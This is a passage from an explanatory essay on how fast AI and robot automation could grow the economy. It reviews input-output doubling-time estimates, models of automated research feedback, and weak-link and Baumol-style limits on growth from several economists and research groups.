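| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 58% | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 50% | 17 months |
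| Solar with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 45% | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries at 2023 costs | 37% | 22 months |

The solar figures are optimistic because they include only four hours of storage, which doesn't last a night, and leave out backup and new transmission lines. The main result is even more optimistic about growth than this table. It allows for scarcer fuel and a new power supply only by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which leaves growth at 70 per cent before delays. An all-electric economy would grow at 50 per cent or less, and in the essay Binder puts its doubling time closer to two years than one. With present technology, that is a better estimate than 1.2 years for growth that continues beyond the first two or three doublings.

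### Delays and consumption

A half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could be producing something, and this delay costs far more when the economy is growing quickly. At today's interest rates, a two-year wait adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of capital. In an economy growing at 80 per cent a year, the same capital could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time.

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so on average they wait about half the building time before the factory is finished. Binder's main result assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the average wait for buildings were two years instead, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 79 to about 48 per cent (before any allowance for mining), and the economy would double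 in about 17 months.

How much people would consume is harder to estimate. Binder uses economists' standard model of saving, in which growth is

(λ − ρ) / η

where λ is the von Neumann growth rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much people prefer to consume now, including because they may not live to enjoy the future. The other term, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The published results correspond to a ρ of about 10 per cent and an η of about 1.5, which turn a maximum growth rate of 95 per cent into 57 per cent. Consumption would still grow rapidly, because it rises with the rest of the economy.

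### Checks from other countries and simpler methods

American industry doesn't seem to be a special case. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current use for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have problems, the doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, with the United States at 1.3.

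Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure in two simpler ways in *The Industrial Explosion*. The first compares the value American manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its plant and equipment. The added value is about half as large, so manufacturing would take about two years to reproduce itself. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run at night and AI could manage them better.

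The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price depends on spreading the cost of the robot factory over many years. If the factory would normally take ten years to pay off, and the number of robots doubles every year, this part of the cost rises about tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one year.

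Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note, and elsewhere in it they give the initial doubling time as "a few years". Their estimate is also not fully independent, since they credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the first method. Still, these two simple sums show that the result doesn't come from some quirk of a 400-industry calculation. American factories produce a large fraction of their own value every year. They don't multiply today because there would be nobody to staff the new ones, and because most of their output goes to consumers or replaces worn-out capital.

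### Converting today's economy

All these doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy instead starts with 105 of its 150 machines making consumer goods, 30 in the machine works and 15 in the steel mills. At first it makes only 30 new machines a year, half of which replace worn-out ones, so it grows by 10 per cent a year. If people maintain the number of consumer-goods machines and put all the additional machines into the steel mills and machine works, the number of machines doubles in 3.3 years. The second doubling takes 1.8 years and the third 1.4.

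The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to the American economy, with 71 industries and consumption held at today's level. Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. At emergency use, the first three doublings of this output take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. At current use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. If new capital arrives half a year late and people save half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency use, and the second takes 2.3 years.

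Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Demolishing shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. This roughly matches a separate estimate by Epoch AI, based on the supply of parts, that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

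Output could grow this fast even if only part of the economy took part. In a simpler calculation, investors put 13 per cent of national output into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years.

In the detailed version, a planner knows the best investment in every industry in advance, and robots are ready for every job from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But companies may have built much of the necessary machinery before automation is complete. Binder does not estimate the size of either effect.

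### Chips

Advanced chips could slow growth more than these calculations suggest. Chip plants are among the most complicated factories in the world, and they depend on long chains of specialised suppliers. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by being larger. But Binder also said the calculation might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry, and had not looked into this in detail.

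The government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so a chip plant in the model needs no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics factory. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delays, including 90 days to make an advanced chip and extra time to get a new plant working, but overall growth hardly changes. So chips probably don't limit an economy that already has enough chip plants, but they could still delay the first few doublings.

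### Old methods and new ones

Factories that no longer employed people would soon change their 2017 methods. They could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Binder finds that these savings alone raise growth at emergency use from 68 to 88 per cent, including delays but not mining costs. Cheaper, less durable equipment would help too. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so almost all that durability would be wasted.

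Some older methods would also become attractive again. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each tonne of steel. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If cheap robots did the work, a mill from 1947 could reproduce itself faster than a modern one. Binder combines the best methods from five different years with the other savings and gets growth rates of up to 184 per cent. The central estimate is 100 to 200 per cent, or a doubling every four to eight months.

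Some of these gains are speculative, because the limits on how flimsy each kind of equipment could be are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements. Energy is a bigger problem. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production limits growth more than any other industry does. An economy without offices and other human needs could grow at 115 per cent a year on fossil fuels, before accounting for delays, but at only 48 per cent on today's solar panels. The doublings in four to eight months therefore need either fossil fuels or a better way to make electricity.

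Binder proposes solar panels that last one year instead of twenty-five and use far less material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, such a system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it. Including the factories and construction delays, this energy supply could double in about 16 days at the fastest. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the 16-day estimate doesn't cover how fast people could build more chip plants or robots.

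### Physical output, GDP and buyers

Binder measures physical quantities and doesn't convert them into GDP. This makes little difference on the steady path, where every industry grows at the same rate, so total output grows at that rate whatever prices are used. But while the mix of industries is changing, machinery may double in months and electricity in years, and the growth of the total depends on the prices used to add them up. Those prices would also change greatly as robots made goods cheaper. Doubling steel and electricity therefore doesn't necessarily double GDP, and is even less likely to double living standards.

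Growth also requires demand for the output, and ordinary needs would provide enough for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, growth would depend increasingly on owners and governments that wanted more factories for their own sake.

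Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder replies that competition between countries would push them toward it. If one country reinvested everything and another only half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years, and could use that output to make weapons. Countries that banned the robots would have to stop every other country from using them. This may be right, but it is a political forecast, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

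## The case for growth that keeps accelerating: machines that do research

Binder's main calculation holds production methods fixed, and in Hanson's main model technology improves at a constant rate. If machines also did research, a larger economy could run more of them, and their discoveries would make the economy larger still. This loop could make growth accelerate, or it could fade because each discovery makes the next one harder.

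### How ideas enter growth models

Most models of research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. One way to write it is

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to more researchers working at the same time. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make technology grow only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

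AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements in their field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples, each of which can only happen once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

Long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/β. Each time technology doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep technology growing at the same rate.

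| Field | Ratio of λ to β | Research effort needed after each doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 8 times as much |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| AI software | probably above 1 | less than twice as much |

Economists estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were fairly steady. The figures for the whole economy and for semiconductors come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades, while research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives a ratio of about 5.

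The figure for AI software is much less certain. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. But Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers, leaving out the computers they use for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both and estimate that each has roughly tripled every year. The efficiency of AI software has also tripled each year, meaning that training a model to a given level takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier, so their ratio is about 1. They also list other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for the most advanced models, ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold. With the same growth in effort,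 the ratio could be anywhere between 0.8 and 2.1.

### When capital does the research

Suppose output is Y = A × K^α, where K is capital, α is capital's share of income, and all other inputs are fixed. Suppose also that machines do all the research and people always assign the same fraction of machines to it. Research effort then grows as fast as capital.

If technology grows at a rate g, reinvestment makes capital grow at g / (1 − α) in the long run. This is the multiplier from Trammell and Korinek's model. More research effort then raises g, while more advanced technology lowers it because ideas get harder to find. Together, they change g at a proportional rate of

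λ × g / (1 − α) − β × g

which is positive if λ/β is greater than 1 − α. So growth keeps accelerating if the research ratio exceeds the share of income that goes to inputs people can't accumulate, such as human labour and land. Growth is then hyperbolic, which means that its rate rises so fast that the equations reach infinity at a finite date.

Suppose machines do the research but people still do most other work, the whole-economy ratio is 1/3, and capital earns a third of income, as it does today. A 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1.5 per cent. The extra research machines improve technology by another 0.5 per cent, and the next round adds 0.25 per cent. The gains add up to only 2 per cent, so growth does not explode.

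If machines do the other work too, and capital earns 95 per cent of income, the same 1 per cent improvement eventually raises the capital stock by 20 per cent, and the extra research improves technology by 6.7 per cent. Each round is several times larger than the one before, so growth keeps accelerating. With a research ratio of 1/3, this acceleration occurs when capital earns more than two thirds of income.

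*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a short proof of this condition, written by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Trammell had found an error in an earlier proof, which Jones published with two other economists in 2019. The new proof also covers machines that wear out, which doesn't change the condition. If machines do only part of the research, the strength of the loop is proportional to their share of it. With a capital share of 95 per cent, machines would need to do only a little over 15 per cent of the research to meet the condition.

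That 15 per cent looks surprisingly low because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between research tasks. If the tasks left to people were harder to replace, they would slow down the rest of the research. Still, the two cases explain why Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the economy's transformation but might not cause it alone. Automating production matters more at today's ratio because it lets people turn nearly all the gains from an idea into more machines.

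### Population and ideas

For most of history, people may have played the part that machines play in this model. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including better ways to farm. In 1993 Kremer modelled a million years of population growth this way and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people, so a population twice as large would double in half the time.

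The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. New ideas now raise income per person much more than they raise population. In 2021 Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because people can turn extra output into more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports Davidson's estimate that human-level AI had a more than 30 per cent chance of arriving in time for growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2100.

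In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson argued that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. This is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but it is little evidence that AI would cause it.

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This weakens another objection Davidson considered, that no part of the economy was growing explosively. However, the money for this growth still comes from the income of a much larger economy that is growing more slowly.

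### Whether automating AI research would be enough

Better AI software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers. If AI did all the research on its own software, doubling the software's efficiency would double research effort without any new chips. Progress would then accelerate if keeping up the pace took less than twice the effort, that is, if the ratio of effort gained to effort needed were above 1.

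With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2. If the first doubling of efficiency took a year, the second would take eight and a half months and the third six months, and efficiency in the equation would reach infinity after about three years and five months. If β were 1.5 instead, the ratio would be two thirds, and the second doubling would take seventeen months and the third two years.

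More and better chips would also add AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that speed each other up, in an economy that spends part of its extra output on further research. In their model, growth explodes if these effects together overcome diminishing returns. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reaches infinity within six years. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they restate the condition for explosive growth as each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returning more than a dollar of output.

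A rough calculation shows why 5 per cent can matter. If AI does 5 per cent of chip research and the ratio for semiconductors is 5, better chips add 5 × 0.05, or 0.25, to the strength of the loop. A software ratio just above 0.75 would then be enough. This again assumes an elasticity of one, and also that factories turn better designs into working chips without delay.

So the simulation doesn't show that automating software research would be enough by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that it would be enough. It gives about 65 per cent for a loop that works only through better chip technology and 80 per cent for one that works only through making more chips. These are judgements rather than calculations, but the order is plausible because a factory can double its chip output without any new ideas.

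Software also may not improve much without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case where better algorithms help only on larger computers, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress. But the evidence may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on, since companies that expect larger computers every year have little reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

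### How much AI research machines do now

AI companies have published several measurements of how much AI helps their own researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it was aiming to build an automated AI researcher.

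Anthropic found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of choices about what to do next in AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Staff it surveyed said Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

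Cunningham and colleagues use the Anthropic survey to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a research ratio of 1, acceleration would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also doubled research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent required.

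They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. With a twofold gain, the top of METR's range, each point would add only about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

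People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but the programmers believed they had worked faster. Faster coding may also not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments. About 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

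None of these figures measures economic growth. AI may be much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, than at running a hospital or designing a road. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability "narrow" and the second "broad", and they think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI software could then improve faster and faster without economic growth speeding up too.

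### What could stop the acceleration

The usual equation wrongly implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the error with a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps have to wait for others. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results.

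Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. The limit rises with better tools, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If it rises as fast as research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but can't make growth accelerate forever.

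We can't tell from past growth rates which of these cases applies, because the number of researchers has probably never grown fast enough for the limit to matter much. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, and suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem to see when extra agents stop helping. Automated researchers also have some advantages over human ones, since new copies start with everything the others know and won't leave to found a rival company.

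Profit may be a weaker motive for research when discoveries come quickly. Suppose an invention earns $10 million a year until a better one replaces it. At 5 per cent interest, the invention is worth about $67 million if the replacement takes ten years on average to arrive, but less than $10 million if it takes one. Companies would pay for less research than the equations assume, unless cheaper research or larger markets offset the loss. Governments could also pay for it, and so could a company large enough to profit from whatever replaced its own inventions.

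Some knowledge also comes only from using things. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to AI, and a shortage of it could stop better algorithms from producing more capable models. Data might grow with the economy, since people who use more AI produce more records. But a road surface that has to last ten years still takes time to test. Simulation can replace some of these tests if people already understand the process well enough.

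AI could also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI improves only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up briefly, then return to the pace of the slower process.

Finite resources would also weaken the loop if the share of income going to land or energy rose. At a research ratio of 1/3, growth stops accelerating when more than a third of income goes to such fixed factors, though it could still be very fast.

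### What infinity means in a finite world

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects output or intelligence to become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the hyperbolic model to an exponential model of an animal population, which describes the early years well but fails when food runs short. A hyperbolic curve could fit for only a few years and still cover an enormous increase, because most of the increase comes near the end.

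Ord also shows that the infinity depends on treating feedback as continuous. In reality, people or machines have to design, build and start using each new system before it can improve the next one. If this cycle has a minimum length, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it reaches infinity only if the cycles get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

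The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the chips they improve, doubling the chips' speed halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But just making an advanced chip takes about 90 days, according to Binder's figures. If no doubling could take less than three months, the acceleration would end after four doublings, or 45 months. Speed would then grow at a constant rate of 16-fold a year.

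The whole economy would also run into physical limits, such as the supply of sunlight, though sunlight would allow output to grow several thousandfold first. Roodman's date of 2047 and the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation are therefore best read as times by which some limit missing from the equations would have begun to restrain growth.

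## The case for slower growth: tasks that machines do not take over

Most of the models so far either let machines take over every task or assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Many economists expect slower growth because they doubt both assumptions. If production needs some tasks that only people can do, extra machines for the other tasks soon add little output. Economists call such a task a weak link because production can't do without it and it improves slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives largely to weak links.

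Even in an economy described as fully automated, a few tasks that machines do not take over could limit growth, so it matters a great deal whether machines do 95 per cent of tasks or all of them.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones, including many services, take up more of it.

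Suppose half of a country's workers make televisions and half look after children. Output per worker doubles every ten years in the television factories and never changes in childcare. Households always want televisions and childcare in the same proportion, so workers keep moving from the factories to childcare.

| Year | Workers in childcare | Total output | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
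| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 67% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 30 | 89% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 40 | 94% | 1.88 | 6% |

The factories improve as fast as ever, but the economy grows more and more slowly. Total output can at most double, because half the workforce was already looking after children. Even if televisions needed no workers at all, moving everyone to childcare would only double the number of children looked after.

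Childcare also becomes more expensive relative to televisions, since nobody would do it for less than a factory pays. This is Baumol's cost disease. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the real example of televisions becoming cheap while health care and childcare take more of household budgets.

### The ceiling on output

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to automation. In their model, an economy produces output from many complementary tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Growth then depends less on what the economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

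If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and technology is otherwise constant, their production function simplifies to

1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

Y is output, b is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Machines are spread evenly over their tasks, and workers over theirs. With no automation, b is zero and output equals L. As people build more machines, the first term on the right shrinks, and with unlimited machines it disappears. That leaves

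Y = L / (1 − b)²

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do half of all tasks, output can reach at most 4 times what the same people would produce without machines. The ceiling rises to 100 times when machines do 90 per cent of tasks, 400 times at 95 per cent and 10,000 times at 99 per cent. For any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling is L × (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is output without machines and b is the share of tasks machines do.

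| Share of tasks that machines do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 350 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 120,000 |

Two effects produce these numbers. When machines do 95 per cent of tasks, all the workers can move to the remaining 5 per cent, putting twenty times as many people on each. This raises output twentyfold even at an elasticity of zero, when no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work, which raises output by another factor of twenty. The formula therefore supports Binder's view that growth could continue even if a few tasks still needed people.

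A ceiling also doesn't prevent fast growth below it. Suppose machines do 95 per cent of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and output starts at 10 times what people would produce alone. Each machine does as much as one worker and costs what an unaided worker produces in a year. If people invest half of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, output doubles four times in about eight years, with the doublings taking 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.9 years. The fifth takes 13 years. A sixth is impossible because output has by then reached 320 times what people would produce alone, and the ceiling is 400 times.

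### How automation can continue without faster growth

The ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. If they take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling grows at a constant annual rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ. For example, if the elasticity σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling grows by 2 per cent a year.

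Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why growth and the labour share stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over tasks for at least two centuries. In their model, each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, but as machines become abundant, their products get cheaper and people spend a smaller part of their income on them, which lowers it. In one example, machines start with no tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Capital's share rises to about a third and stays there, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks.

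So continued automation doesn't imply accelerating growth. The same reasoning applies to research, where weak links can prevent the explosive growth that full automation would produce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### A history of automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate how much of past American growth came from automation, then use the result to simulate the future. In both the January and March drafts, they warn that the numbers may change.

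No statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT to list, for each industry, at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

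According to the March draft, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to these machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, even if the existing machines had improved just as quickly.

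The figure of 81 per cent matters for the ceilings above because "machines do 95 per cent of tasks" could mean 95 per cent of all the tasks on such a list, or 95 per cent of those that people still do. If machines do 95 per cent of all tasks, the human share falls from 19 to 5 per cent and the ceiling is about 25 times today's output. If they take over 95 per cent of the tasks that people still do, it is almost 700 times. These ceilings assume that people are equally good at every task, the elasticity is 0.5, and labour earns 58 per cent of income, as in 2023. At an elasticity of 0.3, they are about 8 and 90 times today's output.

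### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Infinitely good and abundant software would add about 2 per cent to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1 per cent at 0.3. If AI did the same for all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by half at 0.5 and by just under a fifth at 0.3.

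These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. In this example, AI replaces half of all labour, measured by pay. If the displaced workers became equally productive at the remaining human tasks, output would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 48 per cent at 0.3. That assumption is too generous in the short run, since few accountants could quickly become electricians, but over decades it is more realistic than assuming that everyone stays in their old task. Investment in more machines would raise output further.

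### Three long-run paths

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the last few tasks. The figures in the table come from the March draft.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3 per cent of tasks | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
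| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near today's level | Up to 19% a year, approached very slowly |
| Machines do everything by some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |

If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In the January draft, output in 2040 is 4 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth, which amounts to only 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. By 2060 it is 19 per cent higher. In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13 per cent. In Jones's slides for a talk in May, it is 15 per cent.

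The near-term result has therefore been fairly stable, but the long-run result has not. It depends on the strength of the loop between automation and research, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

(0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve each year, and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above one. With x at 1.7, the result is just under one for an elasticity of 0.3 and 1.3 for the January elasticity of 0.5. The evidence on past automation isn't enough to tell whether the result is above or below one.

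Jones and Tonetti also simulate a much faster future, in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and comes close to 10 per cent by 2040 (13 per cent in the May slides). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some of the tasks. The starting rate is already about twice the long-run American average, so this isn't a forecast from present conditions, but it shows that weak links can coexist with very fast growth if machines remove them quickly enough.

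The estimates of past automation are the least reliable part of the work. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results. According to the March draft, if machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The main historical finding would nearly disappear, and the loop would be much weaker, at about 0.6.

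### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) also contains weak links but predicts much faster growth. The weak links arise because tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. In the model, people invest in chips and better AI software, which together determine the available computing power. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of human tasks and supplies more AI workers for each task. These workers raise output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

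Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in this model can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. For growth to exceed 30 per cent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They had expected weak links to slow the economy much more.

GATE's 30 per cent isn't comparable with Jones and Tonetti's 81 per cent, because it refers to human labour tasks that AI takes over, but it is still far from complete automation. Under the ceiling formula, unlimited AI workers in 30 per cent of tasks could raise output to about 2.5 times its starting level, if people were free to move to the other tasks and once other capital had caught up. At 20 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that ceiling in five years. GATE's growth lasts because AI keeps taking over more tasks.

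This rapid automation requires enormous investment. The model assumes a planner who knows in advance how AI will develop and invests the amount that makes people best off over time. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than a hundred times the $200 billion a year that Epoch AI uses as the starting level. Growth would then reach 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less.

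In a more cautious version of the model, investors are unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, developers underinvest in research, and displaced workers never find other work. Growth is still 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation. This is better evidence than the main result because it doesn't depend on perfect foresight or on workers changing jobs easily.

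Even the cautious version of GATE leaves out some important obstacles. It doesn't distinguish physical from mental work, so it doesn't account for the separate need for robots, and it ignores shortages of training data. But it also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, and including that would make growth faster.

### How much depends on the elasticity

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of tasks while people stay in their current tasks. With an elasticity of two thirds, as in an example in *GATE*, output becomes 2.25 times as large, but with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 it becomes only 1.19 times as large.

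Both values come from studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. GATE uses a survey with estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a different survey with a mean of 0.3, and newer studies that estimate between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures. When wages rise, firms use more machines in tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. The published estimates include both responses, but the elasticity between tasks should include only the first. If they are right, GATE's figure is probably too high.

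The income earned by computers also suggests a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, because computer prices fell faster than use rose. If tasks were easy to substitute for each other, people would have spent a larger share of their money on the tasks that computers made cheap. But the data come from 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI.

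The elasticity could be higher over decades than over a few years, because firms can redesign products to avoid expensive tasks. A house built from factory-wired panels, for example, needs less of an electrician's time. Both models hold the elasticity constant.

### How much depends on the pace of automation

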